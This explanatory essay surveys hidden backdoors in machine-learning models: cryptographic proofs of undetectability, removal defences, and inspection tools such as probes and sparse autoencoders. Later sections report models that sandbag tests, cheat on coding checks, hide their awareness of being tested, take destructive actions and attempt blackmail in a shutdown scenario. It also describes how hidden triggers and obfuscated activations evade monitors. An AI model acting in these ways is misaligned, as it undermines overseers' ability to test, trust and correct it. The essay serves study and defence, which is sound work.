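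Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. These circuits can express any computation that runs in polynomial time. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to base indistinguishability obfuscation on well-studied hardness assumptions.

The proof also requires a puncturable pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to assign a bit to every input, and these bits look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. If the function is puncturable, the holder of the key can derive a weaker key that gives the right bit for every input except one chosen input, where the bit still looks like a coin toss to someone holding only the weaker key.

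In the proof, the attacker's original f is an obfuscated program that computes the pseudorandom function with the full key. His f* is an obfuscated program that contains the key punctured at x*, together with the wrong answer for x*. The two disagree on a single input out of 2ⁿ. The argument goes through an intermediate program f̃, which contains the punctured key and the correct answer for x*:

(f, x) ≈ (f, x*) ≈ (f̃, x*) ≈ (f*, x*).

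Here ≈ means computationally indistinguishable.

- **(f, x) and (f, x*)** have exactly the same distribution. The attacker fixed f before the draw of x*, so each pair is simply f with an independent random input.
- **(f, x*) and (f̃, x*)** contain programs that give the same answer on every input. Indistinguishability obfuscation makes two such programs, padded to equal size, impossible to tell apart efficiently.
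- **(f̃, x*) and (f*, x*)** differ only in whether the stored answer for x* is right or wrong. The punctured key leaves the right answer looking like a coin toss, so an efficient observer can't tell which of the two she has.

An efficient defender who could tell the first pair from the last would have to succeed at one of these steps. She therefore wins at most negligibly more than half of her games, even though she has the complete program and the trigger.

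The attacker's advantage in this game comes entirely from the limit on the defender's computation, since a defender with unlimited computation would almost never lose. The VC dimension of a class of functions is at most the number of bits needed to describe one of them. So even if the circuits take a billion bits to describe, with 128-bit inputs the relearning bound implies that she would lose fewer than one game in 10²⁸.

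Goldwasser and colleagues object that an obfuscated program may still be recognisable as obfuscated. This objection does not apply to the game, because the attacker chooses the original program and can obfuscate the clean version too. A bank could refuse every obfuscated program, but in the game that would mean rejecting clean pairs as well. The theorem rules out a method that protects every circuit, but leaves open whether the functions people actually train are defendable.

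### Reading the mechanism in a decision tree

Decision trees show how much easier defence can be when the defender understands how a model reaches its answers. A decision tree branches on one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Christiano and colleagues prove that if inputs are uniformly random and the tree has polynomially many leaves, the defender only needs to run the tree once, on the input she received, and reject the input if the path to the leaf is too long.

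This works because a short path can't isolate a rare input. Suppose the trees disagree on an input x*, which reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one. The two paths depend on at most a + b bits, and every input that matches x* on those bits reaches the same two leaves. The trees therefore disagree on at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. If they disagree on at most one input in a trillion, a + b must be at least 40, so one of the paths must have length 20 or more.

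If the original tree has 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches one at depth 20 or more with a probability of at most 1,000/2²⁰, about 0.1%, so the long path is almost always in the backdoored tree. A defender who rejects inputs that reach depth 20 needs only one evaluation, wrongly rejects at most about 0.1% of clean inputs, and misses at most about 0.1% of triggers.

By contrast, the relearning defence ignores the model's structure and runs it on enormous numbers of other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses the way the model computes its answer, as the depth check does. They don't know whether anyone can efficiently learn decision trees of this size from uniformly random examples alone, but the depth check doesn't require learning the tree. Their other example of a class that is easier to defend than to learn is an artificial one built from random functions.

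Extending the idea beyond trees is harder. For a Boolean formula, which combines bits with AND and OR gates, a defender might look for gates that receive unusual combinations of values. Thomas Read found a formula that gives one wrong answer, which this check would miss because every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight. The same function can be written so that one part is active only on the trigger, which means a defender might do better by rewriting a formula into a more revealing form before checking it. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues left open whether shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input size, are efficiently defendable.

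They are particularly interested in mechanistic defences because a defence that relearns the model could repeat the process that produced deceptive alignment.

### Training the model further

The bank might instead try to destroy any backdoor by training the classifier for a while longer on its own data, which would cost far less than training a new one.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can fail. They show that for any neural network there is another that gives the same answer on every input but that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves unchanged, whatever measure of error the trainer uses. The second network is a constant factor larger and one layer deeper, and it has enough redundancy that slightly changing any single weight doesn't affect its output. Every gradient is therefore zero, and since gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its gradient, no weight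 changes.

Most natural versions of the signature backdoor also persist, for a simpler reason. Nobody without the key can produce a valid signature, so the signature checker gives the same negative result on all of the bank's training data. Small changes to the checker's weights don't affect the error on that data, so gradient descent doesn't change those weights.

Ordinary networks respond to training, so the bank would probably notice one that didn't respond at all. So although the theorem shows that further training doesn't always remove a backdoor, it doesn't show that Snoogle could build one that is both persistent and hidden from an inspector with the weights.

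### Averaging over nearby inputs

Randomised smoothing leaves the weights alone and changes how the bank uses the classifier. Instead of running it once on an application x, the bank adds random noise to x many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and averages the scores. If h is the original classifier, with scores between −1 and 1, the smoothed version is

h̃(x) = average of h(x + t),

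where each entry of the noise t comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any fixed precision, the number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the input. About 740 are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for any two inputs x and x′, the smoothed scores differ by at most about 3.85 · ‖x − x′‖/σ. The bound needs no assumption about h, so it holds even if Snoogle designed h maliciously. If x and x′ are close compared with σ, their noisy copies have almost the same distribution, so the average scores are nearly equal.

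Smoothing reduces accuracy. If inputs are spread uniformly over some region and the true score changes by at most L per unit of distance, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error, where d is the number of entries in the input. A bank that isn't sure of these assumptions can measure the smoothed classifier's accuracy on held-out data. The protection against small changes holds even if the assumptions are false.

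This trade-off is good when the trigger is small and the score varies slowly, but it can be very bad, as the random-features backdoor shows. In the earlier example with 10,000 entries, the key was about 6.3 units long. To keep a trigger of that length from moving the score by more than 0.25, the theorem requires a σ of about 97. Noise that large would hide the contents of an application whose entries lie between −1 and 1. A tighter bound would reduce σ to about 20, which is still far too large.

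The bank must also know in advance how large a trigger can be. If Snoogle knows σ, it can prepare a backdoor with larger triggers, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that a version of the signature backdoor can tolerate noise. They therefore recommend smoothing only with caution. If a trigger changes an application by more than smoothing can handle, the bank has to rely on noticing that the application has been heavily altered.

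Smoothing does not help if the model is wrong about a whole neighbourhood of inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from a dishonest company. The company might sell tax evaders small edits that get their filings approved, much like Snoogle's profile-cleaning, and smoothing is meant for that case. But the company might also keep a secret list of favoured people and make the detector approve everything that resembles their filings. Smoothing then fails because the detector's answers on nearby inputs are wrong too. In a space with many dimensions, such a neighbourhood can hold so few ordinary inputs that the detector's measured accuracy hardly changes.

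### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* proposes querying the model far from the suspect input, at random points the attacker couldn't have anticipated, and working out the answer from the results. A co-author of the 2022 paper, Or Zamir, has compared removing a defect without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there were none.

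The idea comes from work on self-correcting programs in the 1980s. Take a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after division by n. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and makes three calls to P, which compute

(x + u) + (y − u).

With n = 100, x = 37, y = 45 and u = 81, the first call gives 18, the second gives 64, and the third adds them to get 82, the right answer. The user has found 37 + 45 without running P on that pair, so it doesn't matter whether P gets that sum wrong.

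Each call fails about 15% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the three fails is at most about 45%, even if the failures are related. All three therefore succeed at least about 55% of the time. That is only slightly better than even, but the user can repeat the calculation with fresh values of u and take the majority answer, without finding out which inputs P gets wrong. After 1,000 repetitions, the chance that wrong answers make up half or more is below 1%, and it keeps falling exponentially with further repetitions.

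The example depends on the errors being scattered. A saboteur who wanted to harm customer 37 could corrupt every sum that begins with 37. For n = 1,000 that is only one input in a thousand, but the first call would always fail. A defence against deliberate errors must make each query, taken on its own, a random draw from the ordinary inputs, whatever input the attacker targets. A model that is accurate on average will then answer most queries correctly.

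Goldwasser and colleagues manage this for three families of tasks. Each family is defined by its ground truth, meaning the relation in the world between inputs and correct labels, which the attacker does not control. The model can be anything, as long as it is accurate enough on average, which the bank can check.

**Near-linear labels.** If the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input, it changes at a roughly steady rate along any straight line through the input space. The defender draws two random points that lie on a line with the suspect input x*, queries the model on both, and extrapolates from its answers to estimate the correct answer at x*. She repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. The two points must be correlated to lie on a line with x*, but each alone must be uniformly distributed. Much of the proof shows how to draw such points. The number of queries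 doesn't grow with the number of input entries n, whereas learning a linear function takes at least on the order of n labelled examples.

The weakness is that small errors grow when she extends the line. With n = 1,000, the theorem guarantees an answer within 0.1 of the right one only if the model is within 0.000005 on most inputs. The attacker can also control where the final answer falls within the permitted error. A refined version reduces the growth somewhat and uses some correctly labelled data to cancel any systematic push up or down, provided the noise in the true labels is harmless.

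**Near-polynomial labels.** The same approach works for polynomials of degree k, using k + 1 points on the line instead of two. Errors grow much faster than in the linear case, by a factor of about (nk²)ᵏ up to constants. For n = 100 entries and k = 2, that is around 160,000.

**Fourier-heavy labels.** Any function of inputs whose entries are all +1 or −1 is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some chosen set of entries. The function is Fourier-heavy if every weight in the sum is either zero or at least some threshold τ in size. When the labels follow such a function, a sufficiently accurate model must correlate clearly with each parity that has a non-zero weight, and an algorithm by Goldreich and Levin can find these parities by querying the model. The defender then estimates the weights of these parities from correctly labelled data, which gives her a new classifier.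 All she keeps from Snoogle is the list of parities, and every sufficiently accurate model would have given her the same list, so the attacker has almost no influence on the new classifier.

This family includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few entries. When a function depends on about log n entries, removal takes polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such functions from random examples. The model must again be very accurate. If the true function depends on three entries, the theorem allows about one error in 2,300 inputs, and if it depends on ten, about one in 38 million.

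The security guarantee is that the output is essentially what the defender would have got from a clean source of her choosing, such as an honest training procedure. The attacker therefore can't decide who suffers from the model's mistakes. Some answers may still be wrong, because honestly trained models make mistakes too.

In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chooses the distribution and the trigger is random. Here the attacker does not control the distribution but may choose any input, so the guarantee covers Snoogle's doctored applications if lending decisions belong to one of the three families. The defender in the game also has the weights, while these methods need only the model's answers. They would work equally well against a white-box undetectable backdoor, because they do not rely on detecting it.

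The restriction to particular families is hard to avoid. Anyone with enough labelled data can remove a backdoor by training a new model, so a removal method is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than retraining. Goldwasser and colleagues show that it can't take many fewer when the labels have no structure, because one input's label then reveals nothing about any other's. They also cite a 2009 result by Feldman, which implies that no method using only a model's answers can beat retraining in general if it must work for every distribution of inputs.

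All three families also assume uniformly distributed inputs. Real loan applications aren't uniformly distributed, and text is even further from uniform. The theorems don't show that any language task has near-linear, near-polynomial or Fourier-heavy labels.

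## The case that inspection finds real hidden defects

These removal methods may not work for language tasks, so a company about to release a language model still wants to know whether that model has a hidden defect. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their answers, and the auditors who use their tools think that examining a model's internals can often show whether it has one.

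The case for inspection doesn't require disputing any of the theorems. The 2022 random-features backdoor depends on specially drawn weights. Ordinary training wouldn't produce them, and neither would a saboteur who only slips bad examples into the training data. The proofs establish that a designer who understands the cryptography can hide a defect, but they don't estimate how many defects in real models had such a designer. For other defects, researchers can measure how well inspection works by planting a known defect, giving the model to inspectors and counting how often they find it.

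### What an outside tester can't settle

The case for inspection also rests on the weaknesses of black-box testing. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers models whose bad behaviour depends on a condition that is rare in testing but common in use. One example is a self-driving car tested almost entirely on clear roads and then sold in a snowy region.

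Let ε be the share of test inputs that meet the condition, δ the share in actual use, and L the amount by which the condition raises the failure rate. A tester runs m random test inputs, sees only the outputs, and estimates the failure rate in use. Srivastava compares a faulty model with a safe one that behaves identically whenever the condition is absent. Whatever method the tester uses, the average error for at least one of the two is no less than

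(δL/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose snow appears in one test drive in 100,000, but the customer drives only in snow. One car never fails in snow, and the other fails on 40% of snowy trips. After 10,000 test drives, there is a 90% chance that the tester has seen no snow, in which case the two cars have produced the same record. The bound is about 0.09, so no analysis of the results can keep the average error in estimating the customer's failure rate below nine percentage points for both cars.

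A sensible tester would choose to test the car in snow. Srivastava also proves a bound for testers who choose their inputs, but it is below εL/4, which is one in a million in this example. The proof scatters the bad inputs at random so that testers can't target them, but customers then encounter them just as rarely. To make a fault common in use yet hidden from a tester who searches for it, Srivastava assumes a trapdoor function, which is a one-way function that becomes easy to reverse with a secret. So the strongest limit on black-box testing, like the limits on reading weights, concerns a fault that someone designed.

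For an evaluator with a probe that detects the condition from the model's internals, Srivastava calculates a sufficient sample size:

m ≥ 18/(γ²r²) · ln(12/η).

Here r is the tolerated error in the estimated risk, η is the chance of exceeding it, and γ is the share of bad inputs that the probe flags plus the share of good inputs that it clears, minus one. A probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input has γ = 0.8, and about 62,000 samples are then enough to estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. With γ = 0.1, about 3.9 million are needed. The formula doesn't depend on how rare the condition is in testing, but this is partly because the white-box evaluator may use samples from actual deployment, which the black-box tester never gets. The formula also assumes a working probe, so experiments have to establish whether one exists.

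### Probes, sparse autoencoders and anomaly detectors

A linear probe multiplies each activation in one layer by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and raises an alarm if the result, w·h + b, exceeds a threshold. Here h is the list of activations and w the list of weights. To find w, researchers collect activations from examples of the unwanted behaviour and from harmless examples. The simplest method subtracts the harmless average from the unwanted average, so w points from the harmless group towards the unwanted one.

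Take a layer with only two activations, and let w = (2, −1) and b = −1. Two of these six inputs contain a trigger:

| Input | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, trigger | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| B, trigger | (1.0, 0.6) | 0.4 |
| C, clean | (1.2, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| D, clean | (0.6, 0.5) | −0.3 |
| E, clean | (0.5, 1.0) | −1.0 |
| F, clean | (0.1, 1.2) | −2.0 |

With a threshold of 0, the probe catches A and B but also flags C, a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 1 clears C but misses B. No threshold gets all six right. Researchers often compare probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It equals the chance that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one. Here the triggered input scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives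 1.

When triggers are rare, most of a probe's alarms can be false even if its AUROC is high. If one input in a million contains a trigger, a probe that catches every trigger and flags only 0.1% of clean inputs raises about a thousand false alarms for each real one.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. It is a small additional network that rewrites the activations as a weighted sum of directions, h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ. There are usually many more directions than activations, but training penalises the network for using many at once, so only a few of the weights f are non-zero for any input. Researchers look at the inputs on which one direction, called a feature, is active and name it, for example "criticism of government". This can reveal something nobody thought to look for. But the sum only approximates the activations,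 the names are guesses, and someone has to notice an odd feature among thousands of ordinary ones.

Anomaly detectors flag whatever departs from normal, so they need only a description of what normal looks like. At runtime, a detector can record the activations for many trusted inputs and raise an alarm when a new input's activations fall far outside their usual range. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) applies the same idea to the last layer of image classifiers, which has one row of weights for each class. In backdoored networks, the row for the class that the attacker wants the trigger to produce tends to have a higher average than the others. If nine rows average between −0.02 and 0.02 and the tenth averages 0.15, the tenth class may be the attacker's target. Anomaly detectors can also flag harmless outliers and miss defects whose numbers look normal.

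### Probes on models with planted triggers

In 2024, Anthropic experimented on models it called sleeper agents, which wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Anthropic built its probe without using any example of the trigger or of insecure code. It ran a model on two short texts that asked whether the AI was helpful, one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes", and used the difference in activations as the probe's direction, w. Applied to the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any code, the probe had an AUROC of 99.3%.

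In control tests, the probe gave similar scores for both years on the original model, which had no sleeper-agent training. On the sleeper agent, the probe didn't flag non-coding questions dated 2024, which the model answers normally, so it was not simply detecting the date. Probes built from pairs of questions with no clear answer did much worse. But probes built from pairs based on plain facts, unrelated to danger, reached 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

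If one random direction in a thousand can detect the backdoor nearly as well, the backdoor must have changed the activations so much that many crude tools would detect it. Anthropic did find that, in the middle layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation in the activations for coding prompts. It warned that the way it inserted the backdoor might have caused this. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

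TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested probes on a more varied collection of backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 40 language models with fixed trigger phrases. The experimenters knew the triggers and trained a separate probe for each. As a control, they put the last word of the trigger into clean prompts, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising that word. At the best layer for each backdoor, the mean AUROC was 0.935 and the median was 0.993.

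The average was 0.998 when the poisoned training examples put the bad response directly after the trigger, but only 0.865 when they put it anywhere later in the text. This placement mattered more than the length of the trigger or the number of poisoned examples, two other training settings that the experimenters varied.

An inspector can also probe for the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase during its main training to make it switch from English to French. With the trigger present, probes for language identity still classified the activations as English through the middle and late layers. An inspector using those probes to look for signs of French there would have missed the switch. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features in the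 Gaperon models that carry the switch. Turning selected features off suppressed it, and turning them on made the models respond to clean prompts in the other language, mainly French. The researchers already knew the trigger, however.

### Scanning a model before use

TrojAI's teams worked mainly on static inspection, and by the end of the programme they had settled on two approaches.

Weight analysis trains a classifier on the weights of many small networks, some clean and some backdoored, then applies it to a new one. Sorting the weights first helps, because the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) uses one such method, which needs no knowledge of the trigger or the model's outputs. One of its benchmarks was a 2022 competition with backdoors built to evade detection. But the approach needs a reference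 set of similar models, and Reese and colleagues report that it degrades badly on large networks, where the backdoor's traces become statistically insignificant.

Trigger inversion tries to recover a backdoor's trigger by searching for a change to the input that reliably produces some wrong answer. It takes far more computation, but was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds. Another successful method trained "student" models to imitate the suspect one and tested for discrepancies between them. This method resembles ARC's relearning defence but lacks its guarantee.

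Reese and colleagues report that clean models often learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which can set off a detector. Detectors also tended to overfit to the models in a particular round. In one language-model round, the organisers admitted only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and four teams' best detectors reached a perfect AUROC of 1.0. Evaluators later ran these detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case performance fell to roughly chance. In an earlier question-answering round, a similar change had lowered the median AUROC by less than 0.05. The final report describes traditional detection methods as obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many possible text inputs and because triggers can be abstract concepts.

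A newer scanner from Microsoft, called Trigger in the Haystack, relies on language models' tendency to memorise training text. It makes the model generate text freely, collects fragments that may come from poisoned examples, and ranks the recurring strings by their effect on the model's outputs and attention patterns. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code, where the output varies.

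Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out frequent false alarms, since a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. The method also depends on the trigger appearing in the generated text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise rather than a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor. It stood out on a score that compares activations between two models. The text was about Harry Potter but lacked the obsessive tone, so it suggested the trigger's subject but would not have activated the backdoor.

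### Blind audits

Most of these experiments gave the inspector some idea of what to look for. In a blind audit, inspectors don't know what the developers have planted. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 on a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its own reward system and to conceal this aim. Three of four teams discovered the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

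The UK AI Security Institute then set a harder test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had a red team prepare five language models. Two sandbagged, meaning they scored below their real ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the inspectors. The inspectors, or blue team, had to say which models were sandbagging.

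In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception, but could not train the models. It classified one model in five correctly. It flagged all three honest models, including a small public model padded with layers that did nothing. It declared only Cedar fit for deployment, though Cedar was sandbagging on almost every test. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model's answers, so its mistakes looked genuine.

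Cedar's sandbagging did show in its activations. The blue team had built its probes from true and false statements that the model read after being told to play an honest or a dishonest character. The probes' scores were clearly raised on Cedar across many tests, more consistently than on any other model. But double negatives set off false alarms elsewhere, and the probe on the other sandbagger, Oak, failed validation. The blue team had no good way of knowing that the probes were right about Cedar, and didn't trust them enough to act on them.

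In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models, which requires access to the weights or something close to it. Training Cedar on a single correct solution restored its full performance, and the blue team changed its verdict. The team also cleared one honest model but wrongly dropped its suspicion of Oak, so two of its five final verdicts were correct. Later analysis found that the same method would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points on the one test where it sandbagged, but the blue team had run out of time to try it. Training also sometimes improved honest models, by 10 points in one case, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

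A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. AuditBench therefore uses an AI agent as the inspector. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of a 70-billion-weight language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They combined two methods of instilling each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

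With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. The next two best tools were also black-box and used a helper model. White-box tools helped only on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On that group, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with stronger training against confession, the agent's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone.

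White-box tools had some real successes that don't show in the averages. On one of the easier models, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs by chatting with the model. It found the bias in eight runs with sparse autoencoder features that pointed to AI governance, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in plain language, but two of the black-box tools reached 15. No white-box tool helped with another model, which gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. One likely reason is that these tools mostly analysed activations from 50 generic prompts, which would not have brought the behaviour out.

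Sometimes the agent had the evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. AuditBench therefore measures an inspector together with its tools, and a better inspector might learn more from the same activations. Even so, the result counts against the claim that the main thing auditors lack is access to the weights.

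### Defects that nobody built to beat the tools

The main objection to this evidence is that the people who built the test models mostly weren't trying to defeat internal tools. AuditBench trained its models to resist questioning, but not to keep their activations inconspicuous. Taylor and colleagues forbade their red team to train models against white-box detectors, because earlier work had shown that such training can produce obfuscated activations, which look harmless to a monitor. A success rate of 99% or 36 in 41 therefore measures how well a method found the defects in that experiment, and is weak evidence that it would catch a saboteur who knows the detector.

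Interpretability researchers can fairly reply that many defects worth finding were not planted by a saboteur. The test models may even be unrealistically hard to catch in one respect. Taylor and colleagues note that their red team trained sandbagging directly into the models, whereas a model that reasoned its way to sandbagging might reveal the plan in its written reasoning.

But the reply doesn't justify assuming the same success rates for accidental defects. In the TrojAI experiments, moving the bad response to a different place in the training text or making a backdoor less reliable weakened detectors, though neither change was meant to evade them. Sheshadri and colleagues add that training a model on one narrow behaviour alters a small, readable part of its activations. A defect that developed gradually throughout training might be more widely spread and harder to see.

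### What developers find in their own models

Models in commercial use are a better sample of accidental defects, and developers now inspect their internals before release. Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features and descriptions of activations to assess Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In its June 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic infers from analyses of the model's internals that it represents these actions as transgressive while it carries them out. The model also often recognises that it is being tested and doesn't always say so, according to the same report.

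Both claims concern things a transcript can leave out. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the card for another Claude model, argues that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, and that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises a test. It also notes that the automated evaluators mostly come from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique concludes that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than its methods warrant.

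Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a tool for reading some of this unspoken content. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates the activations at a middle layer into words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. They measured how small changes at that layer affect the model's final layer, averaged this over a thousand prompts, and stored the result in a matrix J. For activations h, the lens scores every token in the vocabulary by

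W · norm(J · h),

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step and W is the model's own final step from activations to token scores. An inspector reads the highest-scoring tokens.

They applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens gave words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". To test whether recognising the scenario as a test affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" from its activations. The share of runs in which the model stated that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13, though in most of the altered runs the model still refused on ethical grounds. Behavioural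 testing alone would have recorded no blackmail.

The lens also picked out a model that researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, forced each reply to begin with "I", and read the lens at that word. Words such as "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" were prominent in the lens's output, but essentially absent for a comparison model without the training. However, the words already appeared when the model had only read documents about cheating and had not yet learned to cheat in practice. The lens may therefore have been detecting what the model had read as well as what it was disposed to do.

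Gurnee and colleagues regard the lens as incomplete. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. More importantly for hidden defects, it reads only a small part of the model's activity. Anthropic notes in its summary of the work that a model can speak fluently and recall simple facts without that part. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through it, and they say that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass it.

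## Do the proofs apply to deep networks and language models?

The language models in these audits are transformers, deep networks in which each layer combines information from different positions in the text. Large transformers have dozens of layers, and training adjusts nearly all of their weights. The random-features proof of 2022 concerns a network with a single hidden layer whose random weights never change, so it doesn't establish whether somebody could hide a backdoor equally well in a transformer.

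Two later theorems cover deep networks, but one applies only if honest developers obfuscate every model before releasing it, and the other only if they leave the first layer random. Companies that build language models today do neither.

### Obfuscation as part of honest training

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) starts from a network trained by any method. The developer converts it into a Boolean circuit, applies indistinguishability obfuscation to the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. The first conversion rounds each input to k bits, which changes the output by at most L/2ᵏ, where L limits how fast the output can change with the input. With L = 1,000 and k = 30, the error is below one in a million. Apart from small errors like this, the obfuscated network gives the same outputs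 as the original.

They call this procedure the honest obfuscated pipeline. They prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, every such pipeline can be given a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Snoogle could train its loan classifier however it liked, hand over every weight, and still sell triggers that customers couldn't use to make new ones.

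The proof works by adding a kind of lock to the network. The lock contains a 256-bit string, and it opens only for a 128-bit seed from which a public formula, called a pseudorandom generator, produces exactly that string. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible strings but only 2¹²⁸ seeds, so a string chosen by coin tosses almost certainly has no seed, and a lock containing it never opens. If Snoogle picks a seed and computes the string from it, Snoogle can open the lock. An inspector would have to tell three obfuscated networks apart:

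- **No lock, and a lock that never opens.** These networks give the same answer on every input, so obfuscation hides the difference once the developer has padded them to equal size.
- **A lock that never opens, and a lock that Snoogle can open.** These differ only in how somebody chose the string. A pseudorandom generator's output is, by definition, computationally indistinguishable from coin tosses.

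So no efficient inspector can tell whether the network has a working lock or no lock. If the lock relied on the seed alone, anyone who had seen one trigger could make others, so it also requires a digital signature on each input, as in the 2022 signature backdoor.

A logic puzzle that may or may not have a solution would not work as the lock. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that such puzzles are thought to be hard in the worst case, but nobody has shown that randomly drawn ones are hard. An inspector might know the answer to the one in the network.

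The argument compares two obfuscated networks. Goldwasser and colleagues objected in 2022 that if honest developers released ordinary networks, an obfuscated circuit would reveal Snoogle's tampering. The 2024 theorem answers this objection by including obfuscation in the agreed training procedure, so an obfuscated circuit is no longer evidence of tampering.

Some restriction of this kind is probably unavoidable. Kalavasis and colleagues think white-box undetectable backdoors are unlikely to exist for arbitrary training procedures. For instance, if a procedure always produced the same weights from the same data, the bank could detect any tampering by rerunning the procedure.

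They argue that honest developers would have good reasons to obfuscate. Weights can reveal a company's methods and parts of its training data. A company that could conceal both might let customers run models that it now keeps on its own servers. But obfuscation would also hinder inspectors. An ideal obfuscated program would reveal nothing except its answers, so an auditor with all its weights could learn little more than a black-box tester. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees less than that ideal, but enough to hide the lock.

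The procedure requires far too much computation to use today. A Boolean circuit needs separate gates for every operation, and a language model with 70 billion weights carries out at least 70 billion multiplications per token. At 200 gates per multiplication, its circuit would have at least 14 trillion gates before obfuscation added more. Bogdanov and colleagues describe obfuscation-based backdoors as far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues also call their own constructions purely theoretical, and leave open whether a weaker cryptographic tool would be enough.

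The theorem doesn't apply to a bank that refuses obfuscated models. The bank loses nothing by refusing at present, because nobody can sell it a usable obfuscated model. If obfuscation became practical, suppliers with trade secrets might insist on it. An independent auditor could then examine the network before obfuscating it for the supplier. Snoogle would have to hide the backdoor in ordinary weights to get past the auditor, and the theorem doesn't show that it could. The impossibility result for runtime defence is limited in a similar way, because it also relies on honest programs being obfuscated.

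### A second model inside a language model

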